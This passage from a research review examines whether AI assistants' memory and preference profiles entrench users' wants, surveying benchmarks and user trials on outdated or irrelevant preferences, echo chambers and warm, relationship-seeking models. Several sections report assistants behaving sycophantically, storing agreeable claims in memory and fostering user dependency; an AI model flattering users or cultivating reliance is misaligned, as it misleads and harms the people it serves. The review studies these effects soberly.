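A defender of profiles can accept all these findings and still argue that they don't show entrenchment. The experiments measure what a model writes in a single reply, whereas entrenchment happens to the user over time. The student may read that she did nothing wrong in skipping the study session, feel guilty anyway and apologize the next morning. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine whether mirrored explanations shape people's beliefs over time, or whether agreeable advice affects their behaviour.

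The experiments mostly concern blame, opinions and mistaken claims, whereas critics of profiles worry about wants, such as wanting the answer without the explanation. Giving the student the answer she asked for isn't sycophantic in itself, but if she asks whether reading worked solutions is a good way to prepare for the exam, it would be sycophantic to say yes because her profile records that she likes them.

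This reply works against anyone who uses a sycophancy score to measure entrenchment. The two could still be related, because an agreeable assistant could contribute to the loop that critics describe. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,600 tasks for what it calls persistent sycophancy, in which an agent accepts a user's claim and writes it into memory, and a later chat relies on the note without access to the original conversation. If the assistant agrees that worked solutions suit the student best and stores this, it will base its next answer partly on its own earlier agreement.

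That would entrench the claim in the record, but not necessarily in her own thinking. Bensal and colleagues' results on retraction are somewhat reassuring, since the memory systems largely stopped misleading the model once the user had admitted her mistake. But she had to change her mind first, and an assistant that rarely objects gives her fewer reasons to.

To link agreement to entrenchment, an experiment would have to vary agreement separately from memory. At the beginning of a term, researchers could ask students how much they want to work from hints, giving them time to think. They would then randomly assign each student to one of four assistants, two that use a preference profile and two that don't. In each pair, one assistant would answer as usual, and the other would give the same help but object wherever an experienced tutor would.

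After ten weeks, all the students would switch to a new assistant with no profile and no default, which would offer a hint or an answer for each problem. They would then read a good argument for hints and choose again. The researchers could compare both sets of choices with what each student had said at the start. The trial would have to be large. If each student made one choice, a simple comparison of two groups would need about 290 students in each, by a standard calculation, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in the share choosing answers. The trial would need fewer students if each made several choices, but more if it compared the profile's effect between the two kinds of assistant.

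If agreement helps entrench momentary wants, students who had a profile and heard few objections should choose answers more often than those without a profile, depart further from what they wanted at the start, and be harder to persuade. The profile should make less difference among students whose assistant objected. If it made just as much difference for them, the repeated default would be the more likely cause, and making assistants less agreeable would not solve the problem.

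## Do assistants apply old or irrelevant preferences?

An assistant can also misuse a profile by bringing up personal facts where they aren't relevant. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing* describes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah who had told his chatbot that he had a wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to mention it so that the chatbot wouldn't include her in a trip he was planning. The chatbot then kept bringing up the divorce in unrelated conversations. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that the divorce might be stretching him thin, and when he complained about a bad day at work, it blamed his stress on the divorce too. He objected, but he said it "wouldn't let go of it".

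At first the chatbot relied on outdated information. After he corrected it, the information was accurate but irrelevant to most of what he asked. Remembered preferences can also be outdated or irrelevant. The student might decide in October to work from hints and still get bare answers in November, or her preference for short answers in statistics might shorten the advice she gets about a rental contract. Fixing the first problem can worsen the second, because an assistant that closely tracks changes in a user's life also has more information to bring up when it isn't relevant.

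### Changes that users don't announce

Real conversations rarely record when or why a preference changed, so *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users. Software sets what a user wants at each point over six months, and a language model then writes conversations to match. In one example, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and starts to prefer direct frameworks. She mentions the new job but not the new preference. If she later asks whether it is better to be respected or liked, an assistant that replies with probing questions is applying her old preference.

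The software links related preferences, so a change of diet can affect restaurant choices and then plans with friends. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing any preferences. When it does, two to five linked preferences take clearly different values, and a short conversation mentions the event but not the new values. Later conversations may or may not reveal them. The model under test then reads the history and picks one of five replies, which differ only in the preference they satisfy. If the preference has changed, one of the four wrong replies fits the old value, so a model that spread its errors evenly across the wrong replies would choose that one in 25% of its errors.

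The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, with an average history of about 163,000 tokens. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without the history, so a model can score below the 20% expected from guessing.

They tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Average accuracy was 25.1% on changed preferences and 27.9% on unchanged ones, and every model did worse on the changed ones. The outdated reply made up 29.2% of the errors on average and more than 25% for every model. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8% of all questions correctly.

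The pattern is consistent, but the gap is small. The models got nearly three-quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their errors had nothing to do with change. The excess of outdated replies also depends heavily on which model wrote the conversations. Outdated replies made up 38.2% of errors when OpenAI's o3 wrote them, compared with 25.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote more than half of the questions. The accuracy gap is better evidence because it was 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three.

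In a smaller experiment, newer models often failed to infer that a preference had changed, even when they were given only the relevant conversations. For each of 200 questions, Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon the conversations expressing the old preference, the one about the life event, and any expressing the new preference. Astra answered 27.0% correctly and Argon 58.0%, no better than with the full history. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for Astra and 11 for Argon.

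People could usually infer the new preference. Given the old preference and the user's messages about the event, a majority of three annotators chose the intended new value in 52 of 60 cases. Their task was easier, though, because they knew which preference was in question.

Outside a simulation, a life event is a much less reliable sign that preferences have changed. Li and colleagues also surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named a new experience they had planned, rated six preferences it might affect on a seven-point scale, and rated them again two weeks later. Of the 470 experiences that went ahead, 17.5% were followed by a shift of at least three points in two to five of the six ratings. The study didn't compare these results with those of people whose plans fell through, so some of the shifts may be ordinary variation in survey answers. Most participants also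 worked in data annotation or AI training. Even at face value, the figure means that an assistant that assumed a large change after every new experience would usually be wrong, so it should ask the user before updating a remembered preference.

### Storing the change itself

Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2% when a keyword search replaced the full history. The search found part of the life-event conversation for 18.5% of the questions, while picking the same number of messages at random would have done so for 22.1%. A keyword search can miss the conversation because it may share no words with the question, as when the conversation is about a promotion and the question is about being liked.

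In Memora, the benchmark that *From Recall to Forgetting* presents, users say that their preferences have changed, which ought to make the task easier. Its score rewards a reply for using current information and penalizes it for using outdated information:

score = max(0, P − λ · (1 − F))

P is the share of required current facts that the reply reflects, and F is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out. The weight λ is the number of outdated facts divided by the total number of facts the judges check. Suppose a reader who has moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction asks for a book, and the judges check for three current facts and one outdated preference. A reply that reflects all three current facts but also recommends a historical biography has P = 1, F = 0 and λ = 1/4, so it scores 0.75.

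Out of a possible 300 points across three kinds of task, six memory systems lost an average of 18.2 to this penalty after a week of simulated conversations and 29.5 after three months. For language models that read the history directly, without extra reasoning, the loss fell from 32.6 to 17.8. This was because the longer histories no longer fitted into their context, and the old preferences dropped out along with much else. In a sample of 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system, 16 came from outdated preferences. All six systems used GPT-4o mini to write their answers, and a stronger model might cope better with conflicting notes.

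*TRANSMEM* (2026) proposes storing each change in a user's preferences as a separate memory. Each record holds the old preference, the new one, the type of change, the reason for it and the date it took effect. For example, a user who joined a hiking group might have switched from quick solo workouts to longer group outings. To detect changes, the system collects several messages that fit an existing topic but mention unfamiliar things, then has a language model compare them with older facts. When the user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant facts and follows their links to records of change, stopping when the next record doesn't seem relevant enough.

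On PersonaMem, a multiple-choice test in which users' preferences change, the system using the larger of two models answered 69.3% of questions correctly, compared with 64.4% for the best rival. With histories about four times as long, it scored 64.7% and the best rival 61.6%. On the 689 questions about users' current preferences in the longer histories, however, it scored 69.2%, slightly below the 70.5% of the memory system Zep. Its advantage came from other questions, particularly those that applied a user's preferences to a new situation.

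The method also depends on the model noticing the change. If the student only mentions that she has signed up for a harder course, the model has to infer that she may now want hints. Li and colleagues told Astra and Argon to write notes from the relevant conversations, recording any changed preference and the reason for it. Both answered less accurately from their notes (21.5% and 42.0%) than from the conversations. A record of this kind would suit the student well when she states the change herself, as she did on that Saturday in October, because a search that turned up "prefers direct answers" could then lead to the rule that replaced it.

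### Ignore, support or dominate

Even an up-to-date preference can be irrelevant to a request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. A search retrieves the preference because it and the request both concern music, and the assistant recommends fast tracks.

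In the RPEval benchmark, a model receives a request and a stored preference and chooses how to use the preference. It can "ignore" the preference and answer as if it weren't there, let it "support" the answer by offering suggestions based on it alongside general ones, or let it "dominate" by offering only suggestions that fit it. If a user likes Thai food, the preference might dominate when they ask for a Friday takeaway, support the answer when they ask where to take visiting relatives, and be ignored when they ask how long cooked rice keeps.

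Feng and colleagues generated 8,255 such pairs and checked a test set of 953 by hand. This is how often people and models chose the correct label when there was one preference to consider:

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

The models were this bad at ignoring irrelevant preferences even though the prompt told them to judge whether each preference applied. When given several preferences at once, people labelled the whole set correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so only 2% to 6% of the time. Disagreements about borderline cases can't easily explain a gap this large, though Feng and colleagues concede that no perfectly objective standard exists for such labels.

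They also report that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences, but the smallest model in the table, Qwen2.5-7B, did worst. The claim fits the results better when there are several preferences and all are irrelevant. GPT-5 never labelled a whole set of these correctly, while Qwen did so 12% of the time. Companies have since replaced all four models, so the figures are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

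Their remedy, RP-Reasoner, treats the wording of a request as a clue to how much the stored preference matters. It uses Bayes' rule:

P(intent | request, memory) ∝ P(request | intent, memory) · P(intent | memory)

A language model can't calculate these probabilities directly, so the method ranks the possible intents twice. For the first ranking, the model generates the request the user would have typed for each intent and compares it with what she did type. The second ranks the intents by how plausible they are given only the assistant's memory of her. The method then picks the intent with the lowest sum of ranks.

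Suppose the student, whose profile says she prefers direct answers, asks how to compute a confidence interval. If she had wanted only the number, she would probably have asked for it. Her wording is closest to an ordinary request for an explanation, so "ignore" ranks first, "support" second and "dominate" third. If only her profile counted, "support" might rank first, "dominate" second and "ignore" third. Adding the two ranks gives 3 for "support", 4 for "ignore" and 5 for "dominate". "Support" has the lowest total, so the assistant gives a short answer first and then the explanation.

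On RPEval, the method raised the share of replies that handled every preference correctly from 6.7% with the best competing prompt to 24.0%. Feng and colleagues also tested it on failures collected from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. The improvement is smaller than that figure suggests. By the stricter measure, which requires every preference to be handled correctly, the method succeeded in 73% of these cases, but a plain prompt already succeeded in 48%. A prompt reminding the model to check whether each memory applied succeeded in only 13%, so a simple warning can apparently make results worse.

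### When the profile gets into everything

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests whole memory systems for three kinds of "over-personalization": irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy. Its 1,700 questions draw on long conversations involving 20 speakers. Some questions have nothing to do with the speaker's interests, such as one about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS after months of talk about cooking. Others look related to those interests but aren't about the speaker. The researchers measure repetition by subtracting from 1 the average similarity between replies to different questions on related topics, so a system that keeps returning to the same memory scores low.

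Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26.2% to 61.1%, depending on the model and the memory system. With GPT-4o mini, the score on unrelated questions fell from 99.9 without memory to 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU, a system that builds a summary of the user. More elaborate systems generally did worse. Some decline was inevitable, because an assistant with no memory can't bring up irrelevant details about the user and so gets a nearly perfect score on unrelated questions without having to judge what is relevant.

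The memory systems nearly always returned something, even when none of the stored items resembled the question. The models then gave the memories more than twice as much attention, per token, as the question. Attention measures how much weight a model gives each piece of text, and it is only rough evidence of what caused a reply. Prompts and filters that made the models more selective improved scores by up to 20%, but the larger improvements often came with lower scores on a separate test of how well the assistant recalled what users had said. Hu and colleagues found no fix that greatly reduced over-personalization without harming recall.

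Their questions are synthetic, and none closely resembles Del Rosario's situation. HUSH-Bench, which *PairPref* (2026) describes, is closer. It tests whether assistants bring up sensitive history uninvited, and compares their replies with those they give without memory and those they give when users invite the subject.

Del Rosario's second complaint is harder to classify. He had mentioned trying to lose weight, and the chatbot brought it up when he wanted restaurant recommendations for a trip on which he hadn't planned to stick to his diet. The goal was current and relevant, and it may well have been one he would endorse on reflection, but he still found the reminder unwelcome. An assistant that applies a user's considered goals on every occasion can therefore be as intrusive as one that applies their momentary wants.

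### How often this happens

None of these results shows how often assistants apply old or irrelevant preferences in everyday use. The benchmarks use simulated users and questions designed to cause errors, Feng and colleagues' commercial cases were all failures, and newspapers report on people who had complaints. Joshua Joseph, the chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told the reporter that memory definitely affects chatbots' answers but "we don't really know how much".

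A company could measure how often its assistant applies old or irrelevant preferences by studying users who agree to take part. For a random sample of their real requests, it would log which stored items entered the model's context and generate a second reply without them. The user would see both replies unlabelled and choose one. She would then say whether each stored item still described her and whether it was relevant to her request. If 5% of replies misused a memory, the company could estimate that share to within about 1.4 percentage points from 1,000 sampled replies. The actual margin would be somewhat wider because replies to the same person tend to be alike.

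This would still miss changes that never reached the profile. To catch these, researchers would have to ask participants about their preferences every few weeks, as Li and colleagues did, and compare the answers with what the assistant had stored.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some of the data needed to answer this question by collecting users' choices between versions of a reply that use memory in different ways. The rest is harder to collect. *From Recall to Forgetting* justifies using simulations by citing the need for consent, privacy protection and manual labelling of how each user's situation changes. Participants could do much of the labelling themselves, but only the companies that run the assistants can log what was in the context for each reply.

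### Whose preference is stuck?

If such a study found that assistants often act on outdated preferences, it would show that those preferences persist in users' profiles, but not that assistants entrench them in users. In HorizonBench, the chief executive has already changed her mind and wants direct advice whatever the assistant does. The benchmark can show that a model fails to keep up with her preferences, but it can't show that the model stops them from changing, because they don't respond to its replies.

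Del Rosario's case doesn't show it either. He noticed what the chatbot was doing, disliked it, and began using separate chatbots for different parts of his life. Lucy Osler, a philosopher at the University of Exeter, worries about people who react differently. She argues that chatbots turn facts about a user into a story and repeat it back as if it were true, which can make the user's existing self-image seem more real. That would be a form of entrenchment, but she presents it as a concern, not a measured effect.

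An old preference is more likely to affect the student through the assistant's default. If the assistant still gives direct answers by default after she has decided to work from hints, it could draw her back to a habit she meant to give up. None of these studies tested this.

Better tracking would remove this risk but would not solve the student's original problem. HorizonBench counts a reply as correct if it fits what the user wants now, and RPEval if it fits the intent behind the request. An assistant with perfect scores on both would never apply her preference for bare answers to her revision or her rental contract, and it would stop giving them as soon as she no longer wanted them. But it would still give her bare answers on Sunday nights before a deadline, when she wants them, whatever she told her tutor at the end of term.

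An assistant that closely follows a user's current preferences could even deprive her of something she values. In HorizonBench, only direct advice counts as correct for the new chief executive, but she might say on reflection that she misses the questions that made her think. Similarly, if the student had a busy month and stopped mentioning the exam, such an assistant might conclude that she no longer cared about hints. It couldn't tell from her requests whether she had given up the goal or was only neglecting it.

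## Does personalized use change people's views, attachments and habits?

Only studies of people can show whether months of tailored replies change what users want. The largest experiments concern political opinions and attachment to the assistant. These differ somewhat from a habit of asking for answers, but the experiments give some idea of how repeated exposure can affect people.

### Like-minded feeds

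Long before assistants had memory, people worried that social media would create echo chambers, where a person mostly meets views they already hold and opposing views are absent or discredited. A feed that learns from clicks could create one without anyone intending it, by showing people more and more of what they already agree with.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) first measured how one-sided feeds were. A Facebook classifier gave each active adult user in the United States a score from 0 (left) to 1 (right), and each page or group got the average score of its audience. Sources at 0.4 or below counted as liberal and those at 0.6 or above as conservative. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of what they saw from their own side and 14.7% from the other. Only about one user in five got more than three-quarters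 from their own side. Political content made up about 7% of the median feed, so much of what came from like-minded sources was presumably family news, jokes and hobbies.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 users who had agreed to take part. For three months around the 2020 presidential election, they moved posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower in the feeds of some users, chosen at random. Such posts made up 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group. After the election, the researchers found no measurable difference between the two groups on any of eight attitudes, including ideological extremity, hostility towards the other party and belief in false claims. The sample was large enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more, where a standard deviation is a measure of how much people typically differ from the average.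 Meta, which owns Facebook, had staff on the team, but the academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication.

This is strong evidence against the simple echo-chamber theory that a like-minded feed keeps people's views fixed and that reducing like-minded content would help those views change. It is weaker evidence about how the views formed. Participants had held their political views for years, and three months of a different feed might not undo an opinion that a feed had helped form over a decade. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content rather than increasing it. Most of the replacement content came from sources that were neither like-minded nor opposed, so participants saw few additional opposing arguments. They also became more likely to engage with each like-minded post they still saw, which may mean they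 had not lost their taste for such posts.

### Asking a chatbot instead of a search engine

Chatbot users can word their questions in a way that favors what they already believe. A student who thinks the government should cancel student loans might type "student loan forgiveness" into a search engine, but complain to an assistant about what her degree costs and ask for the reasons to cancel the debt.

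Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether people search more one-sidedly when they chat. They gave each of 115 people in the United States one of three topics: student debt, universal health care, or federal money for cities that shelter undocumented immigrants. Participants ran at least three searches and then wrote a short essay. Some used a conventional search page, and others used a chatbot running on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems searched the same 47 documents, with similar numbers on each side. The researchers then calculated

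confirmatory querying = share of queries favouring one's own view − share favouring the opposite view

The result was 1.5% for the search page, 15.0% for the chatbot and 16.2% for the chatbot with links. People typed only three or four queries each, so the difference is about half a query per person. One likely reason for the difference is that people write to a chatbot in full sentences and put more of their opinions into them.

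Everyone then read two new articles, one from each side. On a five-point scale, people who had used the search page agreed with the article on their own side 0.8 points more than with the other. The gap was 1.8 to 1.9 points for chatbot users, but their opinions had not shifted and their essays were no more one-sided. Search users also favored their own side when choosing what to read, opening an average of 4.5 articles that supported their view and 3.3 that opposed it, so comparing queries alone makes the search page look more balanced than it was.

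In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues gave 148 new people a chatbot that either shared or opposed the view each had stated in a survey. They prompted the chatbot to lean toward one side and limited its searches to documents that were neutral or supported that side. They compared these people with the 75 who had talked to the neutral chatbot in the first experiment.

| | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Opposing chatbot |
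|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory querying | 43% | 16% | 12% |
| Essay sentences for own view, minus those against | 52% | 35% | 16% |
| Extra agreement with the article on own side (five-point scale) | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Shift towards own initial view (six-point scale) | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |

The agreeing chatbot had a large effect on what people asked, with each person making about one more confirming query. Its effect on their opinions was about a quarter of a point, and the difference from the neutral group narrowly missed statistical significance. That comparison is also less reliable because the neutral group took part earlier and people were not randomly assigned between it and the other two groups. The opposing chatbot led to more balanced essays but hardly changed what people asked.

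People could tell when the chatbot opposed their views. But those whose chatbot agreed with them rated it as barely more slanted than others rated the neutral one, and the difference was not significant. This weakens the idea that users will correct their own profiles, because they can only correct an effect they notice.

An assistant that remembers its user's politics could behave a little like the agreeing chatbot. Its slant would probably be weaker, because the perspective sycophancy that Jain and colleagues measured was a matter of framing, while the agreeing chatbot also left out the other side's documents. The study took people about 20 minutes, and the chatbot remembered nothing afterwards. Even so, the experiment showed one round of the loop that critics of profiles describe, in which a slanted answer leads to a more slanted question.

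Later studies have tested whether personal information helps a model change someone's mind. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study of political persuasion in which Hackenburg and colleagues tailored arguments to people's demographics or initial attitudes. The tailoring had a small effect compared with changing the model's size, its later training or its rhetorical strategy. The paper also cites a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues found that messages matched to a person's psychological profile were more persuasive than untailored ones. Both studies were about moving people towards a view, which is probably harder than keeping them at a view they already hold.

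### Five days of relationship advice

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how personalization itself affects people over repeated use. In their trial, 992 participants talked to a language model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Everyone had the same topic each day. On the third day, for example, they discussed their boundaries with someone who drained their energy, and on the fifth they planned a difficult conversation.

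The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of three assistants. The control assistant started each day with no information about its user. The second had a memory of earlier conversations, in a summary that the researchers updated every night. The third had a profile based on a long questionnaire that all participants had completed beforehand, covering personality, politics, values, recent life events, hobbies and goals. Participants whose assistant had a memory or a profile rated it as substantially more personalized than the control group rated theirs.

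They did not feel closer to it. After each session, participants chose one of seven pictures of two circles, labelled "Self" and "AI", which overlapped more from one picture to the next. The analysis separates the effect of time from the effect of memory:

closeness = a + b · session + c · memory + d · (memory × session)

Here b is the growth per session without personalization, c is the difference that memory made at the start, and d is the extra growth per session with memory. The estimates were 0.15 for b, −0.05 for c and 0.03 for d, and only b was statistically significant. The survey profile made no significant difference either. People grew closer to the assistant, and found it more competent and useful, because they kept talking to it, whatever it knew about them.

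On the last day, the researchers measured over-reliance by asking participants for up to 20 uses of a paperclip and paying for each one that was physically possible. A help window offered 10 plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and 10 impossible ones, such as slicing loaves of bread. Neither form of personalization led people to accept more of the impossible suggestions. People who had used the assistant with memory accepted about 0.5 more plausible suggestions than the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations.

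That last result is weak evidence that memory makes people rely on an assistant too much. Accepting a good suggestion is sensible, and everyone got the same list, so it wasn't personalized. The comparison was also exploratory, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. They examined 16 outcomes, most of them for two kinds of personalization, so one or two differences of this size would probably appear by chance. At most, the result suggests that some trust built up in conversations about relationships carried over to an unrelated task.

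Participants in all three groups said their conversations became deeper and more intimate, with no difference between groups. But disclosure rose faster with memory when Akbulut and colleagues had a language model count the feelings, opinions, experiences and facts about themselves that people mentioned. The count rose by 0.16 per session in the control group and by a further 0.10 with memory. The extra disclosures were mainly opinions and personal experiences. This analysis was exploratory too, and the difference in the overall average (3.34 with memory, 3.04 without) just missed significance. If the effect is real, memory gradually leads people to add more to their profiles without feeling that they have opened up more.

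Regret didn't differ between the groups, but the questions were about regret over sharing information with the assistant. Nobody asked participants whether they regretted acting on its advice or approved of what they had come to ask it for.

After the first session, people in both personalized groups were less willing than the control group to act on the assistant's advice. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a survey profile. The memory was still empty that day, but the two personalized assistants already shared a set of instructions on how to personalize, so these instructions are the most likely cause. Jain and colleagues' results on agreement suggest a similar effect of instructions, although in their study the assistant became more accommodating, while here users became warier. After the first session, willingness to act on advice rose in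 all groups.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that participants in the trial's control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those in the survey-profile group did not. They suggest that an assistant that recalls earlier conversations seems more like a person than one working from a questionnaire, and so more easily takes a friend's place. This explanation is speculative, and it doesn't account for the same decline in the control group, whose assistant recalled nothing. Every participant talked to a chatbot for five days, so the trial can't show how comfort with human advice would have changed without one.

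### Liking and wanting

Closeness, usefulness and approval concern how people feel about an assistant, not how strongly they are drawn back to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek or continue it. The two usually go together, since people seek out what they enjoy. But people can also want something they don't enjoy, as when a smoker no longer enjoys most cigarettes but still reaches for the next one.

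The distinction between liking and wanting affects what a preference profile records. A thumbs-up is mostly evidence of liking, while a repeated request is mostly evidence of wanting. If what a person likes differs from what she wants, a profile built from her ratings will describe her differently from one built from her requests. Neither profile shows what she would endorse. The student could enjoy getting bare answers and feel drawn to ask for them, but still wish she didn't.

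### Four weeks with a warmer model

Kirk and colleagues' main trial began with 2,028 adults, chosen to match the British population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation and 1,820 finished the trial. Participants talked to an assistant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

The researchers varied how far the assistant behaved like someone seeking a relationship, with humour, simulated emotion, claims of lived experience and signs of interest in the user. Asking for this in a prompt would have been unreliable, because a participant could tell the assistant to behave differently. They changed the model's internal calculations instead. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers to the next. At one layer, the researchers added a fixed list, v, called a steering vector:

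h′ = h + λ · v

Here h is the original list of numbers and h′ is the altered one. The researchers had trained v so that adding it to h made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. The multiplier λ sets how much of v is added or subtracted. They randomly assigned each participant a model with λ set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1, from coldest to warmest. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or British policy, and whether the assistant had a memory of earlier conversations.

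At first, people found the warm models (those with λ above 0) more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the lead was down to 4 points. Ratings of the warm models fell only slightly, by 0.17 points per session or about three points over the month, while those of the cold models rose by 0.19 points per session. People found the two kinds about equally helpful throughout.

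As a measure of wanting, participants rated each Friday how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Users of warm models were sadder by 6 points on average. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all the models, and somewhat faster for the warmer ones, even as people felt less and less that the assistant understood them. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so some of it may be ordinary regret at ending a pleasant routine. More than nine in ten said they had enjoyed the study.

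At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye, for no extra pay. Of those who had talked to the assistant for a month, 44% said goodbye. They were twice as likely to do so as people in a separate study who had talked to it only once, although people were not randomly assigned between the two studies. Goodbye rates did not differ significantly overall between warm and cold models, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

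Kirk and colleagues sorted participants by whether their liking and wanting had gone up or down. For 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a signal of dependency. They estimate that one more person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warm model instead of a cold one. The estimate is one more for every 11 when people who discussed personal matters with a warm model are compared with people who discussed policy with a cold one. The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose feelings changed slightly counts as much as someone in real difficulty. A month with a warm model had no detectable effect on emotional or social health.

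Participants who used a warm model for a month rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future 5.8 points higher than those who used a cold one, after adjusting for their initial answers. A single conversation had no such effect a month later. This is the result most relevant to entrenchment, and because participants were randomly assigned to models of different warmth, it is good evidence that repeated use of an assistant can make people want more of the same. The effect was strongest at a warmth setting of λ = 0.5. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was about as warm as their model at λ = 0.28.

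But the cause was the assistant's manner, not a stored profile. Access to past conversations made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the assistant, or to their emotional and social health. People did notice the access, rating the assistant's memory of earlier conversations at 84 out of 100, compared with 33 when it had none. Memory also made the assistant seem slightly more like a friend than a tool, by 3 points, and made AI systems in general seem more conscious, by 4.5 points. Even without memory, people found warm models more personalized than cold ones, so a friendly manner may already provide much of the feeling of being known.

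Raising λ made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer. In the researchers' tests, its average sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than the trial used. People with warm models therefore probably also had more sycophantic ones, and the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

### What the null results can rule out

Together, the two trials are evidence against the idea that memory alone makes people fond of an assistant or dependent on it within days or weeks. The trials used different models and topics and took place in different countries, and participants in both could tell that the assistant remembered things.

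The trials are less informative about small effects. Akbulut and colleagues planned theirs to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations. With about 330 people in each group, a simple comparison would miss a difference of 0.1 standard deviations about three times in four. Their estimate for closeness is consistent with memory adding nearly a tenth of a step per session, more than half of the growth that occurred without memory.

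Both trials were also short compared with the use that worries critics. Conversations totalled at most 100 minutes in the DeepMind trial and at most 200 in the British trial. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4's interviews did not shift people's judgements, but those interviews lasted only five minutes. A student who consults her assistant about every problem set would exceed all these totals before the middle of term.

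A longer trial of the same kind might still find nothing, because its design prevents the loop from running. The loop depends on someone repeatedly making the same kind of request, so that the assistant can act on what it stored the last time. In the DeepMind trial, participants discussed a new topic each day, and how a person shows affection, discussed on Tuesday, has only a limited bearing on a difficult conversation she plans on Friday. Participants in the British trial could choose from 25 topics, but only within their randomly assigned area, and the researchers set the number and length of the conversations. Because participants were paid to turn up, neither trial could show whether memory changes people's habits by leading them to consult an assistant more often or for more things.

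The personalization in the DeepMind trial was also careful, with instructions for the model to use only details relevant to the current question and not to fixate on any one of them. Del Rosario's chatbot, which kept returning to his divorce, would have failed that standard. The trial's null results are encouraging for companies that meet the standard, but they provide little evidence about less careful personalization.

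The most important gap is that neither trial recorded a specific preference at the start, let an assistant act on it, and then checked whether it had become harder to change. Kirk and colleagues came closest by asking about future companionship, but they didn't ask participants whether they were glad to want more of it. Akbulut and colleagues discuss reflective endorsement as a guide to designing assistants that let people withdraw information they no longer want to share, but they didn't measure it.

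### A trial that assigns the default

A match between a user's profile and her later requests doesn't show which shaped the other. Researchers could find out by randomly varying the profile's contents.

The researchers would recruit people who already use an assistant for their own purposes and pay them for filling in surveys, not for using it. At the start, each person would think through about ten everyday preferences in a dialogue like the one Blair and colleagues designed. These might include whether the assistant gives hints or answers, makes one recommendation or several, and offers a plan straight away or asks questions first. The researchers would keep the preferences on which the person was undecided or leaned only slightly. For each of these, they would randomly either add one of the two options to the person's profile or leave that preference blank. Participants would know that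 the study set some of their defaults, and they could see and change any of them.

The assistant would act on these notes for six months. The researchers would then delete them, and for several weeks the assistant would ask each time which option the person wanted. If people who had "answers first" in their profiles now chose answers more often than people who had "hints first", their earlier preferences could not explain the difference, because the two groups started out alike. If the difference faded within a week or two, the default had only saved people the trouble of choosing. If it lasted, the researchers would ask everyone to use the other option for a week and then choose again. A preference would count as entrenched if people who had the option in their profiles went back to it more often than people in the blank group who had chosen it themselves.

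That would still not show whether the change was bad. Someone who got hints by default may have become good at working from them and be glad of it. An interviewer would therefore show each person what she had said at the start and what she chose now, and ask which the assistant should follow from then on. People might reject a default on principle if they learned it had been set at random, so the interviewer would tell half of them which defaults were random before they answered and the other half afterwards. A person would show the harm critics fear if her preference had moved towards the random note and lasted through a week with the alternative, but she did not approve of it.

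The trial would need to be larger than previous ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 1,570 people in each. Using several preferences from each person would reduce that number. University researchers might struggle to recruit so many people for six months, and they can't edit a commercial assistant's memory, so one of the large companies would have to take part.

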